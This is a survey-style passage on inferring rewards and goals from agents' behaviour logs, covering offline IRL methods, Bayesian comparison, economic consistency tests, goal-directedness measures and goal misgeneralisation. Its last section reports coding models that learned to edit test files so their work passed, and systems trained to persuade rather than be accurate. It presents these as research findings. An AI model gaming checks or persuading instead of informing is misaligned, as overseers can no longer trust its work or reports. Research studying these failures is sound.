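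In *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026) train one network to represent the action values. Its training error combines how badly it predicts the logged actions with how far the anchor action's value is from that action's known reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A second network learns the average value of the next state, which the algorithm uses to subtract the variance that causes the double-sampling bias and then to calculate the reward.

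### Methods without an anchor

Counting choices fails when actions are continuous, such as the movements of a robot hand, because the agent almost never repeats exactly the same one. Chen and colleagues start with a diffusion policy, a network that learns to turn random noise into actions like the agent's. They use it to work out which small change to an action would make it more typical of the agent. This gives the slope of ln π, and also the slope of Q, since V(s) does not depend on the action. They then train a second network to represent action values with these slopes.

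Slopes leave one offset per state undetermined. Instead of using an anchor, Chen and colleagues choose the offsets that keep the inferred rewards small, and give a value of 0 to states in which the task has ended. Each stage runs only once. The method also uses a second log, recorded from a simple reference policy such as one that acts at random, which an observer with only the agent's own log would not have.

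Park's *BiCQL-ML* (2025) alternates between fitting action values to the current reward and fitting the reward to Q(s, a) − γV(s′). While fitting the values, the method adds a penalty that lowers the values of actions missing from the log. For each logged action, the penalty is proportional to ln Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a), which equals −ln π(a | s) under the softmax rule, so reducing it also makes the logged actions more probable. Instead of using an anchor, Park assumes that the demonstrations are informative enough to determine the reward.

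### Confidence intervals

Van der Laan and colleagues ask how certain an observer can be about one number calculated from the reward, such as how much more an alternative policy would earn. Neural networks and other flexible methods tend to smooth their estimates, which introduces errors that carry over into the final number.

To correct for estimation errors, van der Laan and colleagues add an average over the logged transitions that compares the agent's actions and their results with the predictions of the estimated policy and dynamics. Transitions that matter more for the quantity being estimated get more weight. The errors in the separate estimates then affect the result largely through their products, so they can shrink fairly slowly without invalidating the confidence interval. The theory requires every action to have at least some minimum probability in every state.

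For a one-step choice, a standard formula is enough to calculate the standard error. In the fork log, if β = 1, the estimated difference between the corner's reward and the coin's is ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85, with a standard error of √(1/7 + 1/3) ≈ 0.69. The 95% interval, about −0.5 to 2.2, includes zero, so ten forks are too few to be confident that the agent prefers corners.

### Guarantees and tests

| Method | Does it estimate the dynamics? | What it guarantees | Evidence |
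|---|---|---|---|
| *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* | No | A limit on the reward error, based on the errors of the classifier and the regressions | Reward error in a simulated environment |
| Kang and colleagues | No | Convergence to the true action values, with a statistical error proportional to 1/√N for N transitions, if the network can represent them | Reward error in simulated engine replacement |
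| Chen and colleagues | No | Correct action values up to an offset per state, if the diffusion policy is exact | Performance of new agents and correlation with the true reward |
| Park | No | Convergence to a single answer, if the updates are not too sensitive to each other | Performance of new agents |
| Van der Laan and colleagues | Yes in general, but for policy values it can estimate value functions instead | Valid confidence intervals for large logs, with the smallest possible variance | Mathematical proofs |

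Kang and colleagues simulated a manager who decides each period whether to maintain a bus, at a cost equal to its mileage, or to replace the engine at a cost of 5. Their method inferred the rewards with an average error of 3.4% from 50 buses observed for 100 periods each, and 0.12% from 5,000 buses. Rust's method, which was given the exact dynamics and the correct formula for the reward, had errors of 3.6% and 0.40%. A network trained only to imitate the manager still had an error of 46% with 5,000 buses, because its action values did not have to satisfy the equation that connects them to rewards. Adding 100 irrelevant variables to the state raised the error of Kang and colleagues' method to about 11% with 1,000 buses.

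The tests compare GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that estimates V only from transitions where the agent took the anchor. With 200 trajectories and an anchor that made up 16% of the choices, the mean squared error of the reward was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and an anchor share of 25%, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70. With 40 actions, the anchor became rare, and DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

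In both sets of tests, the anchor's true reward was known and the simulated agents followed the assumed decision model. The results therefore show how accurately the methods estimate a reward when their assumptions hold. If a real agent did not follow the softmax rule, the fit might not look any worse, since some reward function fits almost any set of choice probabilities.

Chen and colleagues tested their method on mazes and simulated robot tasks. It took 0.4 to 1.9 hours, including the time to train the diffusion policy, which was roughly two to three times faster than the quickest alternative on each task. The inferred rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true ones, compared with 0.69 for the next best method. Correlation is an imperfect measure here because, unlike STARC, it counts potential shaping as an error, so it favours a method whose default offsets happen to resemble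 those of the benchmark.

Park trained new agents on the inferred rewards for four simulated walking and running robots. With a single expert trajectory, these agents outperformed three imitation methods on three of the four robots. This is evidence that the inferred rewards are useful for training, but many different rewards can train an agent to walk well, and Park did not compare the inferred rewards with the true ones.

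Park's theoretical guarantee is also weaker than it looks. The convergence proof assumes that the two alternating updates together shrink any difference between starting points. At a discount factor of 0.99, a small change in the reward can change the action values by up to 100 times as much, so the assumption may well be false. Park also argues that the expert's policy has the highest return under the inferred reward. But the proof of this gives equal value to every action the expert takes, which contradicts the assumption that the expert follows a softmax policy and takes some of those actions more often than others.

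### What the log does not cover

The bus experiment shows what happens to reward estimates for situations that are rare in the log. The manager usually replaced engines early, so high mileages were rare. The table gives some of the estimates, from 1,000 buses, of the reward for maintaining the engine.

| Mileage | Times in the data | True reward | Kang and colleagues | Rust's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
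| 1 | 7,994 | −1 | −1.000 | −1.012 |
| 3 | 1,060 | −3 | −2.966 | −3.035 |
| 5 | 274 | −5 | −4.966 | −5.058 |
| 7 | 8 | −7 | −6.769 | −7.082 |
| 8 | 1 | −8 | −7.633 | −8.093 |
| 10 | 0 | −10 | −9.361 | −10.117 |

Beyond mileage 6, the network's estimates continue in a straight line, falling by about 0.86 per unit of mileage instead of 1. Rust's method does better at mileage 10 only because the observer specified that the cost is proportional to mileage. Neither method's estimate at mileage 10 comes from choices the manager made there. The average errors reported earlier hardly reflect this problem, because they weight each situation by how often it occurs. Kang and colleagues restrict their formal goal to states that the agent can reach, and describe inference beyond them as ill-posed.

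Actions that the agent never took, such as the empty branch at the 20 shared forks, cause a different problem, because the logarithm of their estimated probability is minus infinity. A common remedy is to replace very small probabilities with a fixed minimum, but the choice of minimum then determines the reward. If β = 1, a minimum of 0.01 makes the other branch better by ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6, while a minimum of 0.001 makes it better by 6.9. The recorded choices support only a lower limit on this difference. If the agent's probability of taking the empty branch were more than 14%, 20 choices without it would be unlikely, so the difference is probably at least 1.8.

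The other methods fill such gaps in their own ways. Park's penalty gives low values to actions missing from the log. This is sensible when the reward will be used to train a new agent, because it keeps that agent from pursuing imaginary benefits. But it also describes the original agent as disliking any action it was never seen to take. Chen and colleagues' preference for small rewards affects the offsets similarly. They also found that performance generally fell when they used only a half or a quarter of the demonstrations, because there were fewer expert actions to determine the action values.

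Coverage matters most for the anchor, because the equation for V links each state to the states the anchor leads to. The log has to show where repeated anchor actions lead, even if the agent seldom takes two in a row. Other things being equal, the error bound for GenPQR is inversely proportional to the anchor's lowest probability in any state. If that probability is 1%, the bound is 25 times as large as if it is 25%.

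A well-chosen anchor can reduce this problem. In the bus example, replacing the engine always resets the mileage to 1, so the observer needs to know the future value of only one state. If maintenance were the anchor, the observer would have to follow each bus up to mileages the manager never let it reach.

Rare situations also determine how large a log has to be. Lazzati and colleagues estimate the dynamics from the log to score candidate rewards. They prove that a sufficient amount of data is inversely proportional to how often the rarest relevant situation appears in the log. If that situation becomes half as common, the guarantee requires twice as much data.

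Records of other agents in the same environment can fill some of the gaps. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) assumes one set of trajectories from the expert and another from a policy that takes the expert's actions at least some of the time and may also try others. The second set shows the results of actions missing from the expert's log. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* needs less, because its guarantee requires plenty of transitions only for the states and actions that the expert visits. In both cases, the extra records improve the estimate of the dynamics but contain no further choices by the agent whose reward is being inferred.

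## Deciding between rival rewards, and whether any reward fits

An observer with several candidate rewards needs to know how strongly the log supports each one. They also need to know whether explaining the behaviour requires a reward function at all, because a simple routine might explain it just as well.

### Bayesian comparison

Bayesian IRL starts with a prior probability for each candidate and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is the probability that an agent with that reward would make the recorded choices:

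P(R | log) ∝ P(R) × Π P(a | s, R)

The decision model gives the probability of each recorded choice under a candidate reward, and the likelihood is the product of these probabilities. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a common combination, a softmax likelihood with a uniform prior. The observer needs the dynamics to work out action values, but the probabilities of the recorded transitions are the same under every candidate, so they cancel, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. When the candidates form a continuous range, the observer cannot score them all. Arora and Doshi describe Ramachandran and Amir's solution, which is to sample probable rewards by a random walk through the space of rewards.

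The fork log is small enough to need no sampling. With β = 2, three candidates compare as follows:

| Candidate reward | Chooses corner over coin | Chooses the branch with both | Probability of the 20 shared choices | Probability of the 10 separated choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner 1, coin 0 | 88% | 88% | 0.079 | 0.00070 |
| Corner 0, coin 1 | 12% | 88% | 0.079 | 0.00000023 |
| Corner 1, coin 0.58 | 70% | 96% | 0.44 | 0.0022 |

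Only the 10 separated forks provide evidence between "corner" and "coin", because both candidates give the same probabilities at the 20 shared forks. Each choice of the corner multiplies the odds in favour of "corner" by e², or about 7.4, and each choice of the coin divides them by the same amount. The log has seven corners and three coins, which leaves four factors of e² and multiplies the odds in favour of "corner" by e⁸, or about 3,000.

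The mixture, "corner 1, coin 0.58", beats "corner" by about 17.6 to 1. But the weight of 0.58 came from the same log, which gives the mixture an unfair advantage. A Bayesian observer would spread the prior over all the possible coin weights and average the likelihood. If every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the ratio falls to about 12 to 1. If the agent might also avoid the coin, so that the weights run from −1 to 1, it falls to about 6 to 1, because nearly all the negative weights fit the log badly.

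These odds assume β = 2. An observer who does not know β has to average over its possible values too, because a change in the noise level can offset a change in the reward.

### Diagnostic situations

Ten thousand more forks where "corner" and "coin" predict the same choice would not change the odds between them. An observer should therefore judge a log by how many diagnostic situations it contains, meaning those where the candidate rewards being compared predict different choices. This is why the maze researchers discarded almost half of their 10,000 runs before fitting anything.

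Under a noisy decision model, two candidates can favour the same action but give it different probabilities. "Corner" and the mixture favour the same branch at all 30 forks. The shared forks still contribute a factor of 5.5 to the mixture's advantage, but this evidence can disappear if β differs between the two kinds of fork. Evidence from a situation where the candidates favour different actions is more robust.

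Bayes' rule only divides probability among the candidate rewards on the observer's list. If none of them fits the behaviour well, the best of them can still end up with a probability near 1.

### Consistency tests from economics

Economists can test whether any utility function, their counterpart of a reward function, could account for a set of choices. The test does not require a list of candidates.

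Suppose an agent has 10 to spend. When apples cost 1 and bananas cost 2, it buys 2 apples and 4 bananas. When the prices are reversed, it buys 4 apples and 2 bananas. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for 8 and spent the remaining 2 on more fruit. If the agent always prefers more fruit to less, its first purchase implies that it prefers the first basket and its second implies the opposite, so no utility function fits both purchases.

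The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out contradictions of this kind, including those that run through a chain of purchases. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave utility function that increases with quantity would produce them. Andrews (2026) stresses in *Revealed Rationality* that because the condition is necessary and sufficient, no further test of the same data could reject a model that passes.

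Afriat's efficiency index measures how severe a failure is. It is the largest fraction e for which the contradictions disappear when a basket counts as affordable only if it costs at most e times what the agent spent. In the example the index is 0.8, because each rejected basket cost 8 when the agent spent 10.

*Identifying Cognitive Radars* (2019) uses Afriat's theorem to detect whether a radar is maximising a utility, based on its recorded responses to probe signals. If the responses pass the theorem's test, the theorem also gives a set of utility functions that fit them. The method recovers only an ordering of outcomes, since any increasing transformation of a fitting utility also fits.

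Passing a consistency test is weak evidence when the choices gave the agent little opportunity to contradict itself. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgeting tasks about risk, time, social preferences and food in 2023. Its average consistency index exceeded 0.997 in every domain, higher than people score in similar experiments, but each task had only two goods and there were relatively few budgets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results vary with the prompt, the model version and the domain. In a study by Wen that Andrews cites, giving a model a persona such as "economist" substantially reduced its consistency.

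When a language model has to answer with a single token, its choice probabilities follow the softmax formula exactly, with the network's raw output scores in place of utilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses this to apply standard economic methods to such choices. But the formula holds whatever the scores are, so a good fit to the choices from one menu is no evidence of a stable preference. That evidence has to come from comparing menus, for example by checking whether the scores depend on the economic content of the options or on irrelevant features. The study found a clear distinction between the two kinds of consistency.

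The fork log passes a consistency test, but this is uninformative because an agent that values the corner and the coin equally could make every recorded choice. More generally, consistency does not show that an agent calculates utilities internally, as the forum post *Can we learn much by studying the behaviour of RL policies?* points out. Consistency also does not limit what the agent might be pursuing.

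### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare a reward-based explanation with a mechanical one. They call a system an agent if a goal best explains its behaviour and a device if a direct rule from inputs to outputs does. With equal prior probabilities,

P(agent | log) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where each M is the average probability of the recorded actions over all the explanations of that type.

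In the test, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent wants one balloon and takes a best step towards it except when it makes an error, and the method averages over possible error rates. Each possible device reacts only to its last move and to what is in front of it, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The table shows how surprising the path was under each type of explanation, measured as the negative logarithm of the path's probability, so lower is better.

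| Path | Surprise as a device | Surprise as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 if goals can change, 92.1 if not |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

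The inefficient route to the blue balloon is still strong evidence of a goal, because the balloon is hard to reach by accident. For the path with a change of goal, the conclusion depends heavily on which agents the observer considers. The evidence strongly favours the device explanation if agents must have fixed goals, but it favours the agent explanation by an even larger margin if their goals can change.

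For the random path, the method gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, but this only means that the device explanation is slightly better than the other. Both explanations are poor, because choosing each of the four moves with equal probability would give a surprise of 100 × ln 4 ≈ 138.6, which is lower than either figure in the table.

The same comparison works on the fork log. A device that reacts to the type of fork has two unknown probabilities, one for taking the shared branch and one for choosing the corner over the coin. If all values are equally likely beforehand, the average probability of the log is 1/21 × 1/1,320, or about 0.000036. For a reward-driven agent with β = 2 and a coin weight between 0 and 1, the average is 0.00066, which is 18 times as high. Part of this advantage comes from fixing β in advance, whereas the device's probability is averaged over every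 possible error rate.

Orseau and colleagues also consider a universal version, in which an explanation's prior probability depends on the length of the shortest program for it. This version has a problem similar to the one Armstrong and Mindermann raise about simplicity. A program that interprets goals is itself a device, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the fixed length of that interpreter to the description. One remedy is to count computing time as well as length, which lowers the prior probability of a device that has to plan.

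### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

Instead of sorting systems into two types, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much a given utility function helps to predict behaviour. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

MEG(U) = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln P_β(a | s) − ln(1/k) ) ]

Here P_β is the softmax-like policy for utility U, k is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over the agent's decisions. The expectation is over what the agent actually does. The formula compares the best prediction based on U with a random guess, so a system that acts at random scores 0.

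In one example, a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction of its move has an average log-probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 for a 50/50 guess. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19, while a mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69. Doubling the utility function doesn't change the score, because the best β halves.

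The maximum also covers negative values of β, which describe an agent that tries to make U as small as possible. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time therefore also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they are measuring how unlikely the result is to be an accident. They also suggest fixing it by making the score negative whenever the agent does worse than chance. This symmetry affects the separated forks, where choosing the corner 7 times in 10 means avoiding the coin 7 times in 10, so "corner" and "coin" both score 0.08. Over all 30 forks, "corner" scores 0.37 per fork and "coin" 0.15.

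When the observer does not know the utility function, MEG is the highest score of any function in a chosen class. For weighted sums of corner and coin, MEG is 0.49 per fork. If the class is the functions a neural network can represent, the search may miss the best one, so the score it finds is only a lower bound on MEG.

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions on a small grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff. As they made the agent's choices more random, both scores fell. They then made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the true reward fell, since more policies succeeded by accident, but the score for an unknown utility stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did.

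This is one case of an objection that Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They ask whether a mouse that goes to some cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and conclude that goal-directedness measures only how well a formal model fits a system. The conclusion seems right, but the example is ambiguous partly because the mouse has been observed in too few situations. Replacing the cheese with a different piece would help distinguish wanting that piece from wanting any cheese, but it would not help identify a goal that the observer had never thought to describe.

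MEG depends just as much on the choice of variables. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some utility function defined on its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. Computing MEG also generally requires running other policies in the environment, which an observer with only a log cannot do. The forks don't require this because each choice has a known, immediate result.

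A low score can also mean that the agent lacks the skill to reach its goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore tests an agent's capabilities first, then changes its environment in controlled ways to see whether its apparent goal still predicts what it does.

### Prediction on held-out situations

An observer who has only a log can imitate such an experiment by fitting each candidate reward to part of the log, then checking how well it predicts the choices in the rest. A random split mostly tests situations like those used for fitting, so holding back a whole type of situation is a harder test.

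For example, with β = 2, the 10 separated forks alone give the coin a weight of about 0.58. With that weight, the 20 shared choices together have a probability of 0.44. A table of past choices has no entry for shared forks, so if we fill the gap with random guesses, the probability is about one in a million. A reward should have this advantage over a copy of the policy, though a rule such as "go where there are more things" would also have done well.

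To judge how good a prediction is, the observer needs to know how predictable the agent is. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a measure called completeness:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

A theory's completeness is how much it reduces prediction error from a naive baseline, as a share of the largest reduction possible. A flexible predictor or a table of choice frequencies can estimate the lowest achievable error. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) found that a leading theory of how people value gambles was 95% complete, although its raw errors were large because people's answers are noisy. The best theory of how people try to produce random sequences was only 24% complete.

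For the fork log, the baseline is 50-50 guessing and the error is average surprise. On this measure the mixture is 94% complete, "corner" is 75% complete and "coin" is 20% complete. The score for "coin" comes entirely from the shared forks, since it predicts worse than guessing at the separated ones.

A flexible theory can be complete even if it is wrong. Liang therefore also measures a theory's restrictiveness, which is how badly it fits randomly generated data. The theory of gambles has a restrictiveness of only 0.28 for gambles with two outcomes, on a scale where 0 means it can fit anything. A reward with a separate number for every state and action would score 0 under the softmax rule, so its fit to the log would not be evidence that the agent has a reward.

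Liang also reports a comparison in which black-box predictors beat economic models on the kind of data they were fitted to but did worse in other domains, particularly those with different gambles. A reward function that fits slightly worse than a neural network may therefore still be the better explanation. If a reward function fails to transfer, the failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may have that reward but mistaken beliefs. In the medical example from Bellot and colleagues, even an observer who knows the reward can only place the AI's expected advantage from treatment 1 over treatment 0 between −0.4 and 0.8.

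A stronger rival to a reward function is a short program that describes a routine. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write Python programs that could explain an agent's recent actions, then used Bayes' rule to weight the programs by how well they fitted. It compared this method with behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy actions, and with a method that infers goals and beliefs.

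In one test, the observer saw 20 steps of an agent that followed a fixed script, such as patrolling anticlockwise, and had to predict its next 10 actions in a different grid. The programs transferred better than either alternative. Programs have an advantage when the agent is scripted, but they also did best when the agents were language models doing simulated household chores. Human predictors still did better than the programs on some goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. An observer who proposes a reward should therefore check that it predicts behaviour in new situations better than both a good routine and a copied policy.

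### Choosing what to observe

The observer cannot tell from the fork log whether the agent values a coin on its own or only alongside a corner, because no fork has a coin on one branch and nothing on the other. At a fork like that, the mixture predicts that the agent takes the coin 76% of the time, while a candidate that rewards coins only alongside corners predicts 50%. If the observer could set up such forks, about 20 would typically favour the right candidate by 20 to 1.

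Early work on active IRL had the observer ask for demonstrations in the states where the agent's predicted action varied most across the inferred rewards, as Arora and Doshi describe. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose the dynamics instead. For each available environment, they calculate how much a small change in each part of the reward would alter the agent's policy. Potential shaping doesn't alter the policy, so demonstrations in that environment can't reveal whether the reward has been shaped. The observer then picks the environment that would reveal most about what earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

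These calculations need a rough estimate of the reward, so the method first cycles through the environments. Villin and colleagues prove that after this warm-up, the largest shortfall across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent parts of the reward the environments can reveal, not on the number of environments.

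One test of the method used sets of 100 random mazes with three possible goals. Active selection without the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling through the mazes did with 100. It often chose mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. The agent wandered at random there, which showed that it valued all the other squares equally.

In another test, the observer had 100 demonstrations from sets of 10 randomly generated environments, then had to produce policies for 1,000 new ones. The table gives the worst shortfall, multiplied by 100, for two types of training set. In one, the environments all differed from each other by a similar amount, and in the other, some were near-duplicates and others were unusual.

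| Method | Similar degree of difference | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active IRL without warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active IRL with warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copying the policy in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Choosing environments well mattered most when many of them were redundant. In the last two rows, the reward inferred from a single environment transferred worse than a copy of the policy, which is a warning for anyone whose log covers only one environment. The simulated agents followed the assumed decision model with a known level of noise, so inferring rewards from real agents would probably be harder.

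### RevengeBench

An observer often cannot choose an agent's situations freely, but can still influence them. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) studies this with 75 hidden programs that play five games, including poker and a version of Snake. Language models wrote the programs for earlier tournaments, and some are more than 400 lines long.

Twelve language models acted as the observer. In each of five rounds, the observer saw records of 20 games between the hidden program and various opponents. It could also write up to five opponents designed to draw the program into revealing situations, before submitting a reconstruction of the program. The researchers then ran the reconstruction on situations from new games and measured how far its actions were from the hidden program's. They scored each model by what fraction of this distance it eliminated, starting from a simple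 default program.

The scores ranged from 34% for GPT-oss-120b to 72% for GPT-5. Stronger players were no harder to reconstruct than weaker ones. The researchers also ran four of the models without letting them design opponents:

| Model | Average distance with designed opponents | Average distance from watching only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 |
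| Gemma 4 31B | 0.23 | 0.22 |

The models learned quite a lot from watching alone, and only DeepSeek v4 Pro gained much from intervening. The quality of the experiments seems to explain part of the difference. GPT-5 wrote an opponent that avoided walls so it would survive longer and expose the program to more varied positions, whereas GPT-5.4-mini often submitted one that stood still. Average differences as small as 0.01 mean little, because repeated runs gave unstable results in three of the five games.

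Bayesian selection did worse than repeated revision. When GPT-5 wrote five candidate programs after a single round of observation and chose between them by how well they fitted, its average distance from the target was 0.23. Bayes' rule can't help if none of the candidates is good. But revision often made a good reconstruction worse. Depending on the model, between 16% and 55% of reconstructions ended up further from the target than an earlier version.

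Models that received an imperfect reconstruction of the hidden program while writing a strategy to beat it won more often than models that knew only the rules, but less often than models that saw the program's real code. The reconstructions helped the weakest players most.

The hidden programs were easier to study than many real agents because they did not learn from their opponents or try to conceal their strategies. The observers also only had to reproduce what each program did, without inferring a reward. Two different programs can behave almost identically in every game the observer sees, just as two different rewards can lead to almost identical behaviour. The observer can create a diagnostic situation by building an opponent against which the two programs play differently.

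## The inferred reward, the training reward and the intended objective

A reward function that predicts an agent's choices well, even in new situations, still only describes the agent's behaviour. People who infer one usually want to know more, such as whether the agent learned what its designers wanted. To answer that, they have to separate four things that people call an agent's "goal". The table defines all four and illustrates them with a game-playing agent that earns a reward for collecting a coin and a coding model that can edit the tests of its own code.

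| Term | Meaning | Coin agent | Coding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended objective | What the designers wanted the agent to pursue | Collect the coin | Write code that does the task |
| Training reward | The signal used to train the agent | 10 for reaching the coin, 0 otherwise | A reward when the tests pass |
| Inferred reward | The reward function that best describes its behaviour | A reward for moving right | A reward when the tests pass, even if the code does not work |
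| Internal goal | Anything inside the agent that represents the outcomes it acts to bring about | Unclear, but the network's own estimate of future reward is highest beside the wall at the end of the level | Unknown |

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the coin agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent's training reward matches the intended objective, but its behaviour and the network's internal estimate match neither. The behaviour also differs from the internal estimate, because the agent keeps moving right when it could stay by the wall.

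The coding model shows how the training reward can differ from the intended objective. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies two such models, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained by rewarding code that passed its tests. Both models learned to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks. An observer who inferred "make the tests pass" from their behaviour would have found the training reward but not what the designers wanted. The models' own goal might be to pass the tests or to get a high score from whatever grades their work. They might also have no goal at all, if editing test files is only a habit.

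The coding models are an example of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls goal misspecification, in which developers reward an imperfect substitute for what they want. The report's example is an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that they were correct, without making them more accurate. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, language models trained on four games with loopholes often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. The coin agent is an example of goal misgeneralisation. Its reward was correct, but it learned to pursue something else that was correlated with the reward.

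### Agents that learned the wrong goal

The coin agent played CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. It started on the left and had to get past enemies and obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

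An agent that has lost its skills in a new environment would also earn little reward. To distinguish this failure from goal misgeneralisation, Langosco and colleagues use Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation if a goal (the agent model) explains the behaviour better than a fixed routine (the device model). In a small grid, a policy that went to the goal's old position had a surprise of 14.1 under the agent model and 30 under the device model. Another policy had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started elsewhere. Its surprise was 72 under the agent model and 69 under the device model, which gave it a 7% probability of being an agent.

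An observer can also mistake an accident for a goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later version of the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since an agent often runs into the coin on its way through the level. The trained agent's small advantage may come only from dying or getting stuck less often.

Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in three other tasks:

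| Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Reach cheese that is always in the top-right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere in the maze | Went to the corner |
| Reach a yellow diagonal line | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Open chests with keys, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

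Mini and colleagues studied a related agent in their maze regression. In the line task, whether the agent made a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted it to seek lines or yellow things. The training reward does not settle this, because it never distinguished the two. In the key task, the agent needed only half of the keys, yet it sometimes even tried to reach the ones that the screen displays as its inventory.

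The coin agent's behaviour could be explained by the reward "move right" or by a reward for reaching the wall at the end of the level. To tell these apart, the researchers let the agent pass through the wall. It did so all 114 times that it reached the wall, which supports "move right".

The network's internal estimates supported the other candidate. The training method uses an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the coin's presence had no discernible effect on it. An observer who inspected the critic would therefore have expected the agent to stop at the wall. The critic influences the actor only during training, so it is debatable whether its estimate counts as the agent's goal.

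### Why a log from training cannot separate the two goals

In every training level, the coin is at the right-hand end, so each action in each state has the same value whether the reward of 10 is for reaching the coin or for reaching the end. With the softmax choice rule, or any other decision model that depends only on the rewards, every recorded action, including the mistakes, is therefore equally probable under both candidates. Like the shared forks, these levels leave the odds between the two candidates unchanged, however long the log is. Someone who knows that the designers rewarded coins might start out thinking "coin" is more likely. That belief would be wrong for this agent, and the log would give them no reason to change it.

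Langosco and colleagues relate the problem to a distinction that Amin and Singh drew for IRL in 2016. Some reward functions are indistinguishable because they always rank policies the same way, as a reward and its double do. Others, such as rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the right-hand end, would lead to different behaviour only in situations where the observer has not seen the agent.

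Training has the same limitation as the observer. An agent that seeks the coin and one that seeks the end of the level earn identical rewards, so the reward cannot push the agent from one goal to the other. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this "goal-environment ambiguity" and proves that training under it may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new situations. Which goal the agent learns then depends on the network and the learning algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that are easier to recognise or occur more often than the reward. For example, an agent rewarded for opening chests has to pick up keys before it can open any.

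### How often training has to separate them

Designers can prevent some of these failures by training the agent in situations where the proxy and the intended goal conflict. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent learned to reach coins anywhere in the test levels.

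*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a small share of situations in which the true goal and a proxy call for different behaviour may not be enough to rule out the proxy. Real training stops at a policy whose average return is only close to the best possible. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the two goals call for different behaviour in 1% of levels, a policy that pursues only the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that accepts any policy within 0.02 of the best cannot rule it out. More generally, the paper proves that this failure is possible whenever the share of such levels is no larger than the accepted shortfall.

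They then trained agents in three grid worlds and varied the share of separating levels:

| Task | Proxy goal | Share needed with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese, which is usually in a corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Reach the cheese, which is usually on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Collect keys and open chests | Collect more keys than necessary | About 10% |

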